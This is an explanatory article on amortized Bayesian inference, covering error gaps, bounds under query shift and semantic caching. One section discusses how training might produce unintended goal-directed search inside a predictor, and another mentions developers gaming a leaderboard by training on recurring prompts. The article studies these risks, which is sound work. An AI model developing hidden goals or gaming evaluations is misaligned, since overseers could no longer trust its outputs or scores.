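# When cheap one-pass answers approximate Bayesian posteriors well

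## What is an amortized answer, and why does it matter which questions are asked?

Amortized inference is a method for answering questions about probabilities quickly. A researcher trains a function, now nearly always a neural network, on many example questions. The function can then answer a new question directly, without the calculation that probability theory would otherwise require. The term "amortized" comes from accounting and refers to spreading the large amount of computation used in training over all later questions. The correct answer to each question is the Bayesian posterior, and how close the function comes to it depends largely on which questions people ask and how often. A small medical example shows why.

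### A clinic with three symptoms

Suppose that 10% of the people who visit a clinic have influenza. That figure is the *prior*, the probability of the illness before any evidence about a particular patient. A nurse notes whether the patient has a fever, a cough and muscle aches. Among visitors with influenza, 80% have a fever, 70% a cough and 60% aches; among the others the figures are 10%, 30% and 20%. Within each group the symptoms occur independently of one another. (The numbers are imaginary.)

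The *posterior* is the probability of influenza once the symptoms are known. To compute it with Bayes's rule, we calculate how often each explanation occurs together with the observed symptoms, then divide the figure for influenza by the total. For example, a patient might have a fever and a cough but no aches. Visitors with influenza and these symptoms make up 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0224 of everyone who comes in. Visitors with the same symptoms but no influenza make up 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0216. The posterior is 0.0224 / 0.0440, or about 51%.

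A *query*, written (x, y), is one such question about how probable y is given the context x. In the clinic example, x is the three symptoms and y is "this patient has influenza". The *query distribution* is the frequency of each query, in training or in use. The clinic's queries and their frequencies fit in a short table.

| Fever | Cough | Aches | Posterior probability of influenza | Share of visitors |
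|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.5% | 45.6% |
| no | yes | no | 2.8% | 20.0% |
| no | no | yes | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| yes | no | no | 16% | 6.0% |
| no | yes | yes | 15% | 5.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 51% | 4.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 86% | 3.9% |
| yes | no | yes | 53% | 2.7% |

Eight stored numbers are enough to answer every query of this form. With 30 symptoms, the table needs 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. If the nurse may also leave a symptom unchecked, each symptom has three possible states and the table needs 3³⁰ entries, about 206 trillion. No clinic will ever see enough patients to fill such a table by counting.

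So a function has to replace the table, and it has to generalize, giving sensible probabilities for combinations of symptoms that nobody has seen before. In the imaginary clinic, a tiny function does this perfectly. The symptoms are independent within each group, so each one shifts the log odds of influenza by a fixed amount, and 31 numbers (one per symptom plus a starting value) reproduce all billion entries. But real symptoms interact, and if a cough and a sore throat tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to influenza, adding up their contributions counts the same evidence twice.

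### Looking up, applying a function, computing afresh

There are three ways to answer a query. The first is to look up a stored answer, which is fast but works only for queries already in the store. The second is to apply a learned function in one *forward pass*, a single run of a neural network from input to output with a number of steps fixed in advance. The output is called an *amortized answer*. The third is to compute the posterior afresh for each query. Monte Carlo sampling does this by drawing many random cases from the posterior, at least approximately, and calculating the fraction in which y is true. Variational optimization chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts the parameters step by step until the distribution fits that query's posterior as closely as the family allows.

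An answer is *cheap* here if it takes a fixed amount of computation whatever the query. A forward pass takes the same amount for an easy case as for a hard one, whereas a sampler can run for longer when a case is hard. This definition doesn't count training, which can take a lot of computation. *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose training took more than a million hours of processor time and an estimated 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. The trained model runs on a single graphics processor.

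If working out a posterior takes more steps than the network's fixed budget allows, the network can get it right only if training has already stored the answer, or a shortcut to it, in the weights. Training normally reduces an average error that weights each query by its frequency. Two rows of the table cover two thirds of the clinic's visitors, while patients with a fever and aches but no cough are fewer than 3%, so mistakes about this group barely move the average. If the same network is then used on a ward that admits only patients with a fever, all of its queries will be of a kind that made up only 17% of its training.

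### Where the idea came from

The term goes back to Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*. They asked how people can recognize words and objects within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only one pass from perception to interpretation, when sampling algorithms need many iterations for comparable problems. They proposed that people, like robots, meet many similar problems and don't need to solve each one from scratch.

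The method starts from a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which. It reverses the diagram so that the arrows lead from observations back to causes, and learns each reversed link from samples. The learned links then supply proposals to a sampler, so every query still requires some new computation. On a network of 120 variables, the method was trained on ten inference problems and tested on a different one. With little training, proposals that changed many variables at once did worse than an ordinary sampler, but with more training they reached good answers sooner.

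They also tested the clinic's dilemma on a 12-variable network, comparing a plain table of frequencies with a logistic regression. The regression adds up weighted inputs, much as the 31 numbers above do, with extra terms for interactions. It was clearly better when there were few samples, but the table overtook it once there were enough. This is expected because the table has no built-in error, but each of its entries is estimated without using data from the others.

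A year later, Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for the same reuse in people. They pointed out that most inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering one query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They told 146 participants about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked how likely particular officers were to defect. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, a participant's answer to the first helped to predict their answer to the second (a correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. Gershman and Goodman also asked which inferences are worth storing when memory is limited, and suggested favouring frequent ones over rare ones.

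Current work mostly uses neural networks in place of the tables. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) describes a recipe in which a scientist simulates many datasets from a model, so that the hidden quantities behind each are known, and trains a network to output the posterior for any dataset. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) provides general software for this. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) still uses the reversed diagram, deriving the network's design from it. The resulting networks closely matched Stan, a standard sampling program, on models with more than 6,500 parameters, though typically only when the number of groups was within the range covered in training.

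### Measuring the error and dividing it up

Two measures of distance between distributions recur in this literature. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes/no question it is just the difference between the two numbers. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average logarithm of a ratio:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / p(z) )

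The sum runs over the possible answers z, and natural logarithms give a result in units called nats. The KL divergence is zero only when q and p are identical. If a network outputs 40% where the posterior is 51%, the total variation distance is 0.11 and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. If it outputs 11.5% where the posterior is 0.5%, the total variation distance is again 0.11, but the KL divergence is about 0.26 nats, because the network assigns substantial probability to something nearly impossible. Reversing the arguments also changes the result. In the second case, KL(p ‖ q) is only about 0.10 nats.

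The standard account of where the error comes from is that of Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They split it in two:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q\* ‖ p) + [ KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q\* ‖ p) ]

Here p is the true posterior for one particular query, q is the distribution that the network outputs for it, and q\* is the best distribution for that query that the output format can express. The first term on the right is the *approximation gap*. If the format allows only a single bell curve and the posterior has two peaks, this gap cannot be zero. The term in brackets is the *amortization gap*, the extra error from using one shared function instead of optimizing the answer to each query separately. When the question is whether a single statement is true, the output is one probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Then q\* equals p, so the approximation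 gap is zero and the whole error is amortization gap.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which pair a network that generates images from a few hidden numbers with an encoder that infers those numbers from an image. To find q\*, they optimized the answer for each image separately. With simple bell-curve outputs, the approximation and amortization gaps were 1.43 and 1.34 nats on handwritten digits, 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on a simplified set of small photographs. Training with a more flexible output format reduced the approximation gap on the photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap was still 42.12. On the harder images, most of the error therefore came from sharing one encoder across all images. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on the digits and clothing but did not eliminate it.

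Size is only one possible cause of the gap. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces part of it to a design choice in networks that predict a curve from n observed points. A network that only averages features of the points loses information about their spread, which the width of the posterior depends on. Pooling squares and products as well makes this part of the gap shrink in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, describe a different remedy: start from the network's output and improve it with a few steps of optimization for the query at hand. This improves accuracy but requires more computation for each query.

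Cremer and colleagues took these measurements on training images. Queries absent from training add another error, the *generalization gap*. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, define it as the same difference, KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q\* ‖ p), averaged over new data, for a network that already gives the best available answer on every training example. They trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits for so long that its results on new digits got steadily worse. Refitting only the encoder on those new digits removed most of the deterioration, so the overfitting was mainly in the encoder, the part that gives amortized answers. A more flexible output format does not help with this, and a bigger network can make it worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too little capacity widens the amortization gap, while too much harms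 generalization.

Scientists with a simulator can generate as many training examples as they like, but they must still choose what to simulate. According to *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), the approximation is valid only over the cases that the training simulator can produce. Shreshtth and colleagues likewise report that accuracy falls when the process that generates the data differs from the one used in training.

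### The connection with AI safety

The trade-off between stored and fresh computation also bears on whether a predictor could develop goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a Predictor that takes a statement, such as a forecast of rain in Montreal on a given day, and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want it to be free of "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Such behaviour could arise if training happened to build a search procedure inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives a toy model of when training would favour this. Training has a fixed amount P of optimization to divide among N kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do an amount x of search at run time uses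 up f(x) of that total, so each task gets (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the stored share shrinks and run-time search makes up more of the sum. A pure lookup table never searches, and a penalty on running time favours precomputed rules. A network that can answer most queries from learned patterns therefore has less need for internal search than one that must solve each query anew, though search could still arise. Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, thinks that a fixed-length forward pass makes powerful search inside a network hard to implement, but allows that it may arise where solving the problem directly is the best way to get the right answer. One commenter on the post doubts that anyone knows what architecture such a search requires. Bengio and colleagues rest their safety argument on training that never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its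 answers, and on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, rather than on the absence of internal search.

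## What does a low average error guarantee?

Training reduces the network's average error, weighted by how often each query occurs. If that average reached exactly zero, the network would be right about every query the training process can produce. Real networks don't reach zero, and a small average still allows large errors on rare queries. Simple arithmetic limits how many such queries there can be and how much worse the average can get when the mix of queries changes.

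### Where a small network goes wrong

Suppose the network for the imaginary clinic is too small to represent all eight answers in the table, and gives the same answer for all patients with aches but no cough, whether or not they have a fever. Those without a fever make up 11.7% of all visitors and have a posterior of 3.1%, while those with a fever make up 2.7% and have a posterior of 53%. Networks of this kind usually learn by minimizing the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true outcome. The shared answer that minimizes it is the average of the two posteriors weighted by frequency, or 12.5%. That is 9 percentage points too high for the common group and 41 points too low for the rare one. If the network's other answers are all exact, its average total variation distance from the posterior is still only 0.022.

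The training loss is hardly affected by the problem. Symptoms do not fully determine who has influenza, so even exact posterior probabilities have an average log loss of 0.172 nats in this clinic. The faulty network's loss is 0.191 nats. Someone who does not know the minimum cannot tell whether this loss is due to a flawed network or to hard questions.

Larger networks can learn almost nothing from rare material. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of imaginary people, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer, and trained language models on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 20% of its training text, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters,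 given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% or less of its training text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. The researchers found the same kind of jump when the rare material taught a skill, computing the slope of a line through two points.

Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training that minimizes the average loss uses each unit of capacity where it reduces that loss most. If a biography appears less often than some threshold, the model doesn't learn it, because learning another detail of the web text always reduces the loss by more. Deleting some of the biographies at random therefore increased the number the model learned, since each remaining one appeared more often. Their mathematical account assumes a learner that uses its capacity perfectly, which real training only approximates, but it correctly predicted how the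 threshold changes with model size.

Psychologists have applied a similar idea to people, who make two opposite mistakes with probabilities. In some experiments they neglect the base rate, such as how common an illness is, and in others they move too little from it when they see evidence. *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2020) proposes that both mistakes arise because people answer with a learned function of limited capacity, a "recognition model", which experience has tuned to be accurate on average over the queries they meet. On this account, the function gives too little weight to base rates if the evidence settled most of those queries, and too little weight to evidence if base rates settled most of them.

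*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) summarizes the simulations behind this theory. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a neural network on a range of inference problems and varied its number of hidden units, the values a network computes between input and output. With a single hidden unit, the network reproduced both base-rate neglect and conservatism. In their experiment on people, changing the mix of queries changed which of the two errors appeared. One hidden unit is an extreme restriction, so the simulation is better evidence about the direction of such errors than about their size in a large network.

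The clinic example can also produce base-rate neglect. As long as 10% of visitors have influenza, a network can ignore the base rate without losing accuracy. If an epidemic raises that share to 40%, the posterior probability of influenza for a patient with a fever and a cough but no aches is 86%, but a network that ignores the base rate still outputs 51%.

### The two directions of KL divergence

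The error measure that training averages also affects which mistakes remain. The two directions of KL divergence lead to different answers whenever the network cannot match the posterior exactly. One example is a posterior with two equally high peaks, at −3 and +3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, approximated by a network that can output only one bell curve.

- Minimizing KL(p ‖ q), where p is the true posterior and q the output, heavily penalizes an output that gives little probability to values the posterior considers likely. The best single curve spreads over both peaks, with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 3.2. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and +1, where the posterior has only 2%.
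- Minimizing KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalizes an output that gives probability to values the posterior considers nearly impossible. The best single curve sits on one peak and ignores the other.

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) sets out which methods use which direction of the KL divergence. Neural posterior estimation, a common way to train networks on scientific simulators, minimizes KL(p ‖ q), while variational autoencoders and most neural processes (networks that predict a curve from a few of its points) minimize KL(q ‖ p).

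The choice of KL direction also limits the queries that a network can learn from. Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) doesn't require knowing the posterior, because the simulator supplies the hidden quantities behind each dataset, but the training data must come from the assumed model. Minimizing KL(q ‖ p) can use training data from any source, including real measurements, but it requires formulas for the prior and the likelihood (the probability of the data given the hidden quantities).

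Training a yes-or-no network on actual outcomes with log loss minimizes KL(p ‖ q). In the clinic example, minimizing KL(q ‖ p) instead would average the two groups' log odds rather than their probabilities, giving a shared answer of 5.9% instead of 12.5%. That is closer to the correct probability for the common group but 47 points too low for the rare one.

Mittal and colleagues compared the two directions of KL divergence on several standard statistical models. On a nonlinear regression with 25 input variables, a network with bell-curve outputs had a prediction error of 681 after training with KL(p ‖ q) and 102 after training with KL(q ‖ p). A conventional sampler reached 98, and parameters drawn from the prior gave 832. A low average prediction error did not mean that the posterior was accurate. The distance between the network's output and a set of posterior samples was 36.3 after training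 with KL(p ‖ q) and 35.9 after training with KL(q ‖ p), barely better than the prior's 36.5. Mittal and colleagues warn that this comparison is crude because the samples are themselves approximate.

Settling on one peak is sometimes harmless. In another of their tests, the network had to locate the centres of two clusters of points. The posterior has two peaks because either cluster can be called the first. With a flexible output format, training with KL(p ‖ q) recovered both peaks, while training with KL(q ‖ p) recovered only one and gave slightly better predictions. Leaving out a peak would have been a serious error if the two had been rival explanations with different consequences.

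### What the average can and cannot rule out

An average test error of 0.005 in total variation distance could mean that every answer is off by half a percentage point, or that 99% of the answers are exact and the other 1% are off by 50 percentage points (0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005). In the second case, the network might assign a probability of 50% to something that is certain.

*Markov's inequality* limits how common large errors can be. For any threshold t, the share of queries with an error of at least t cannot exceed the average error divided by t. If the average error is 0.005, at most 1% of queries can have errors of 0.5 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.005. Up to 5% of queries can have errors of 0.1 or more.

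This guarantee holds only for the mix of queries over which the average was taken. Write e(x, y) for the error on a query, and suppose that use makes no query more than M times as frequent as it was in training. Then

average error in use = Σ use(x, y) · e(x, y) ≤ M · Σ training(x, y) · e(x, y)

where "use" and "training" stand for the frequency of each query. The average error therefore grows at most M-fold. If the bad 1% of queries come to make up half of all queries, M is 50 and the average error is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, exactly the maximum that the bound allows. To guarantee an average below 0.05 after such a change, the average in training would have to be below 0.001.

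Combining the two bounds gives the largest possible share of queries with errors above a given size, starting from a training average of 0.005.

| Size of error | Same mix as in training | Some queries up to 10 times as frequent | Some queries up to 50 times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 or more | 5% | 50% | no limit |
| 0.05 or more | 10% | no limit | no limit |

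These are worst cases. When the network that ignores fever is used in the ward that admits only patients with a fever, M is 1/0.17, or about 5.9, so its average error of 0.022 could rise to as much as 0.13. It rises only to 0.065, because the network correctly answers many of the queries that become more frequent. A user who does not know which queries the network gets wrong can rely only on the upper limit of 0.13.

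If a query never occurred in training, M is infinite and the bound gives no protection at all.

Two practical difficulties weaken the guarantee further. First, the training loss is usually in nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so an average divergence of 0.005 nats guarantees only that the average distance is at most 0.05. Second, testers have to estimate the average from a sample. If 1% of queries have bad answers, a test of 100 random queries has a 37% chance of including none of them.

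### Does a larger network help?

An encoder with more capacity should give the same answer to fewer queries, and on training queries it does. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on handwritten digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on pictures of clothing. They also replaced the encoder with one that had no hidden layers, keeping the image generator fixed so that the true posteriors stayed the same. The amortization gap was then 43.22 nats, compared with an approximation gap of 1.91. A more flexible output format reduced the amortization gap to about 13, apparently because its extra parameters also gave the encoder more capacity.

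The larger encoder overfitted the training images, and its answers on held-out images were clearly worse than those of a normal-sized encoder with a flexible output format.

Rui Shu and four colleagues drew the opposite lesson in *Amortized Inference Regularization* and restricted the encoder. In one version, they added random noise to the images the encoder saw in training. They proved that the best encoder, even with unlimited capacity, then blends the answers for nearby training images, giving closer ones more weight. It therefore gives similar images similar answers and cannot memorize a separate one for each. On held-out data, the total gap between the encoder's answers and the true posteriors fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for handwritten digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes of objects, but rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, for characters from many alphabets.

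Part of the improvement may come from the posteriors becoming easier to approximate. The generator and encoder of a variational autoencoder learn together, and Shu and colleagues point out that a restricted encoder pushes the generator towards models whose posteriors a smooth function can approximate. This cannot happen when a scientific theory, or the world, fixes the correct posterior.

A larger encoder shrank the gaps on training images, while restricting the encoder helped on new images after training on small datasets, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. To test their remedy for overfitting, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image generator as the truth and drew a training set of 10,000 images from it. An encoder that kept receiving fresh images from the generator did better on new images than one that saw only the fixed set. Real generators are imperfect,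 and for these a mixture of half generated and half real images worked well. This suggests that restricting capacity can still help when researchers have only a limited number of real examples, but that the main reason for it disappears when they can simulate an unlimited supply of correct training queries, because there is no fixed set to memorize.

Even a well-trained encoder may miss the best answer in one pass. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) show this for a digit described by two hidden numbers, where the encoder's estimate is reasonable but step-by-step optimization gets closer to the best one. They also trained a network to correct its estimate repeatedly, using the direction that would improve the estimate at each step. This network outperformed standard encoders on images and text.

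### When the queries change

The M-fold bound describes how bad the error could get when the mix of queries changes, and recent experiments show how bad it gets in practice. *Posterior SBC* (2025) names the lack of guarantees under such changes as one of the two most pressing problems of amortized inference.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, give an example with a simple correct answer. Ten unknown quantities each have a standard bell curve as their prior, and each is measured once with noise. The correct posterior for each quantity is a bell curve of fixed width centred at half the measurement. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated examples and then gave it measurements that were all close to 2. Each of these was only about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre of the training data, although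 ten such values together are unusual. The network's output collapsed to almost zero width, putting nearly all the probability on wrong values. The network had learned a function that worked on common inputs but differed from halving the measurement elsewhere.

Other changes do much less damage. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained networks to estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear regression and tested them with several kinds of noise. With bell-curve noise, the better of their two designs had a squared error of 1.72. Skewed noise barely changed this. The worst case, in which a fifth of the noise came from a second, distant peak, raised it to 3.36. The network's 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time, partly because they were wide to begin with.

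Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy. The most direct is to train on the new queries even though nobody knows their correct answers. Mishra and colleagues do this by using a consequence of Bayes's rule: for a given dataset, the prior times the likelihood divided by the posterior is the same number for all values of the hidden quantities. If the network's output makes this number vary, the output must be wrong, and training can reduce the variation. With 32 unlabeled examples added, the network was almost exactly right on the ten-quantity problem, even for measurements well beyond any it had seen, and as few as four clearly helped. In a test on air traffic data from 15 European countries, training included unlabeled data from eight of the countries, and the method closely matched the sampling program Stan for all but one of the 15. It worked less well when the likelihood had to be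 estimated.

Mittal and colleagues report a similar benefit from training on the right queries. They tested networks on curves that did not come from the model assumed in training. The prediction error was 14.7 after training with KL(p ‖ q) and 0.155 after training with KL(q ‖ p), both on simulated data. Training with KL(q ‖ p) on the kind of curve used in the test reduced the error to 0.066.

Another remedy is to train on a wider range of queries, so that fewer of the later ones are new. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, trained one network across many related collections of images, giving it a sample from the relevant collection along with each image. What it learned carried over to kinds of distortion absent from its training, and classification based on it was 10–50% better than with other methods on handwritten digits. Ko and Domke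 (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, also give the network a description of the statistical model, as a list of priors and likelihoods. A single trained network then handles models with different numbers of unknowns and observations, and its accuracy is competitive with methods that optimize each problem separately.

Training on a wider range of queries can lower accuracy, because more kinds of query share the network's capacity. Shreshtth and colleagues tested this on regressions whose coefficients always came from a fixed list of possibilities. With five possibilities, the better of two networks had a squared error of 0.04, compared with roughly 5 for a conventional method that treats each dataset separately. With 50, its error rose to 2.4, and its 95% intervals contained the truth only 62% of the time. The simpler network's error was 6.2, worse than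 the conventional method's 4.8, and its intervals contained the truth 32% of the time. The test queries came from the same mix as the training queries, so variety alone was enough to cause the decline.

The remaining option is to do some fresh computation for each query. *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) combines a trained network with a calculation of how well each candidate image explains the blurred one. On blurs like those in training, this method restored images better than a comparison sampler in the same time or less. On wider blurs absent from training, it did about as well as the comparison. Ko and Domke use importance sampling, which draws values from the network's answer and reweights them by Bayes's rule. This improves answers that are already roughly right, but Mishra and colleagues note that it often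 fails for standard networks on unfamiliar data, because the initial answer can be so far off that few of the drawn values are worth reweighting.

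## When are questions repeated, or similar enough, for stored answers to do?

The simplest way to answer a query with little computation is to look it up in a *cache*, a store of earlier answers. A stored answer is as accurate as the calculation that produced it, and that calculation can take as long as needed, so a stored answer may be better than a new one computed quickly. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how large assistants use two caches. A larger model or human reviewers fill the first in advance with answers to the most common prompts, and the second fills up as users ask other things. How much either cache helps depends on how often users repeat earlier prompts.

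### How many queries a list of common questions covers

The popularity of words, web pages and search queries often roughly follows a *Zipf distribution*, in which the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/kˢ. With s = 1, the second most common question comes up half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often.

Suppose there are N distinct questions, s is 1, and the cache holds the K most common. The share of queries it covers is

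(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

Each of these sums is close to the natural logarithm of its number of terms plus 0.577. For a million questions, the sum is 14.39. The top 1,000, a thousandth of the questions, have a sum of 7.49 and so cover 52% of queries. The top 100,000 have a sum of 12.09 and cover 84%. Each tenfold increase in the cache adds only about 16 percentage points.

Assuming a fixed list of questions is optimistic, because people can always ask something new. If the list is infinite, the frequencies have a finite sum only when s is greater than 1. The relevant quantity is then the *missing mass*, the probability that the next query is new.

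To estimate it, write the probability of question k as k⁻ˢ/ζ(s), where ζ(s) is the sum of k⁻ˢ over all k. After n queries, questions with a probability well above 1/n have almost certainly come up, and most of those with a probability well below 1/n have not. The boundary lies at the rank k\* where the probability equals 1/n:

k\* = (n / ζ(s))^(1/s)

Adding up the probabilities of all questions beyond that rank gives

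missing mass ≈ k\*^−(s−1) / ((s − 1) · ζ(s))

Since k\* grows in proportion to n^(1/s), the missing mass shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − 1/s). The values below come from a more careful calculation, which has the same exponent but accounts for chance in which questions near the boundary have come up.

| Exponent s | Missing mass after a million queries | Queries needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
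| 1.5 | 0.9% | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | 11% | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | 32% | about 2,000 times as many |

A small change in the exponent thus separates a cache that soon covers nearly everything from one that never will in practice.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass doesn't require knowing the exponent or assuming a Zipf distribution. It is the share of queries so far whose question has occurred exactly once. A question with probability p occurs exactly once in n queries with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all questions and dividing by n gives the expected share of one-off queries, Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 queries.

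### How often people ask the same thing

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, say that about 33% of queries are repeated or similar, both in web searches and in conversations with language models. The figure for web searches comes from studies published between 2001 and 2003. Several of the researchers work at Redis, a company that sells caching software.

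A newer dataset suggests more repetition. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, examined 120,000 queries from ORCAS, a public log of web searches. About 30% had no paraphrase elsewhere in the stream, so the Good–Turing estimate gives the next query about a 30% chance of being new. An endless Zipf list with s of about 1.13 would give the same share, and with that list, halving the share would take some 400 times as many queries. Repetition was concentrated in popular questions. Among those with 20 or more versions, a cache could in principle have reused an earlier answer for 96% of the queries.

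This dataset probably overstates repetition. Singh and colleagues explain that a language model decided which queries were equivalent, and a program then linked the matches. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group even when A and C are different questions. Human reviewers in the study by Cui and colleagues were stricter than these labels.

Repetition also varies with the subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) puts the share of queries that a cache can answer at 55% for writing code, 45% for software documentation, 12% for general conversation, 10% for law and 6% for medicine. These are best read as rough estimates, because other numbers in the paper are inconsistent with each other. It gives a Zipf exponent of about 1.2 for code and documentation, and reports that the top 10% of queries make up 45% of traffic. With that exponent,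 the top 10% would make up 68% of traffic even if there were only 100 distinct queries.

Prompts also recur on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many duplicates within each month and a substantial number across months. It warns that developers could exploit this by training models on the recurring prompts. People testing chatbots may repeat prompts more often than people who need an answer.

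### How often a reused answer is wrong

To find repeated questions that are worded differently, a *semantic cache* turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If a new query's embedding is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer. This counts as a *hit* even if the answer is wrong.

No single similarity threshold works well for deciding when to reuse a stored answer. Singh and colleagues note that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. "What's the word on my dog having honey?" can fall below a high similarity threshold for matching "Can my dog have honey?", although the same answer serves both. A lower threshold would catch this pair but also let in pairs that look alike and need different answers. They have a language model check borderline pairs in the background,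 so that approved matches can be used for later users. The model agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 such pairs.

*InstCache* (2024) reports that GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache with a fixed threshold, counted 22% of queries from real chatbot conversations as hits at a similarity threshold of 0.90 and 18% at 0.95. A second language model compared the matched queries and judged many of them not equivalent.

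Newer designs let the operator set an error budget, the maximum share of queries that may receive a wrong answer. One, vCache, learns a separate rule for each stored answer and doesn't reuse an answer until it has several test cases for it. Cui and colleagues' design, Surplus, pools this evidence across paraphrases. The table shows the share of queries from the ORCAS log that each design answered from its cache.

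| Error budget | vCache | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of queries | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 1% of queries | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 2% of queries | 6.6% | 11.9% |

About 70% of these searches had an equivalent somewhere in the stream, but with a 1% error budget the better cache reused answers for only 7%, mostly because it is hard to tell which queries are repeats. The 1% is a share of all queries, so a cache that reuses answers for 7% of them could be wrong in one of every seven reuses and still stay within budget.

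Hit rates were higher for chat prompts, where Surplus reached 25.5% at the same budget, but that stream included machine-written paraphrases, so it doesn't show how often people repeat questions. With a stricter language model judging which answers were interchangeable, the hit rate for one ordering of the same stream was only 4.8%.

Even when a new question matches a stored one perfectly, the cache repeats any mistake in the stored answer. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache modelled on vCache with error budgets of 1–5%. The cache answered 6–26% of queries from storage. The budget limited how often the cache disagreed with the language model behind it, but that model was right only 8–38% of the time on these tasks, and 62–92% of the stored answers the cache returned were wrong.

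### Storing parts of an answer

A new query may still share some of its calculation with earlier ones, and Bayesian networks allow exact reuse of the shared part. A standard method, variable elimination, removes the variables a query does not mention by summing over them one at a time, producing an intermediate table at each step.

In *Query the model*, Aslay, Ciaperoni and colleagues (2019) worked out which of these tables to keep. One of their examples is a survey network in which age and sex influence education, and education influences occupation, city size and means of transport. Summing over age and sex leaves a table of how common each level of education is. Any query that doesn't involve age or sex can start from that table.

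The value of a stored table is the work needed to build it multiplied by the probability that a query can use it. A table that sums over more variables saves more work, but fewer queries can use it, because those queries can't mention any of the summed variables. A stored table adds nothing when a larger stored table already contains its result. Aslay and colleagues' algorithm finds the best selection of tables for a given storage limit and elimination order, working from the smallest tables to the largest. A simpler rule, which repeatedly adds the table with the largest extra saving, achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

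They had no record of real queries, so they generated 250 random ones for each network, each asking about one to five variables. Storing 20 tables cut the average computation by 70% on Pathfinder, a 109-variable network for diagnosing lymph node diseases. The cut was about 50% on two networks for interpreting electrical recordings from muscles, but only about 10% on one for adjusting insulin doses and on one for treating mildew in wheat. On the mildew network, the saving was about 70% for queries about one variable and under 10% for queries about four or five. The average saving on that network rose to 50% when the random queries favoured variables late in the elimination order, because more of the stored tables could then be used.

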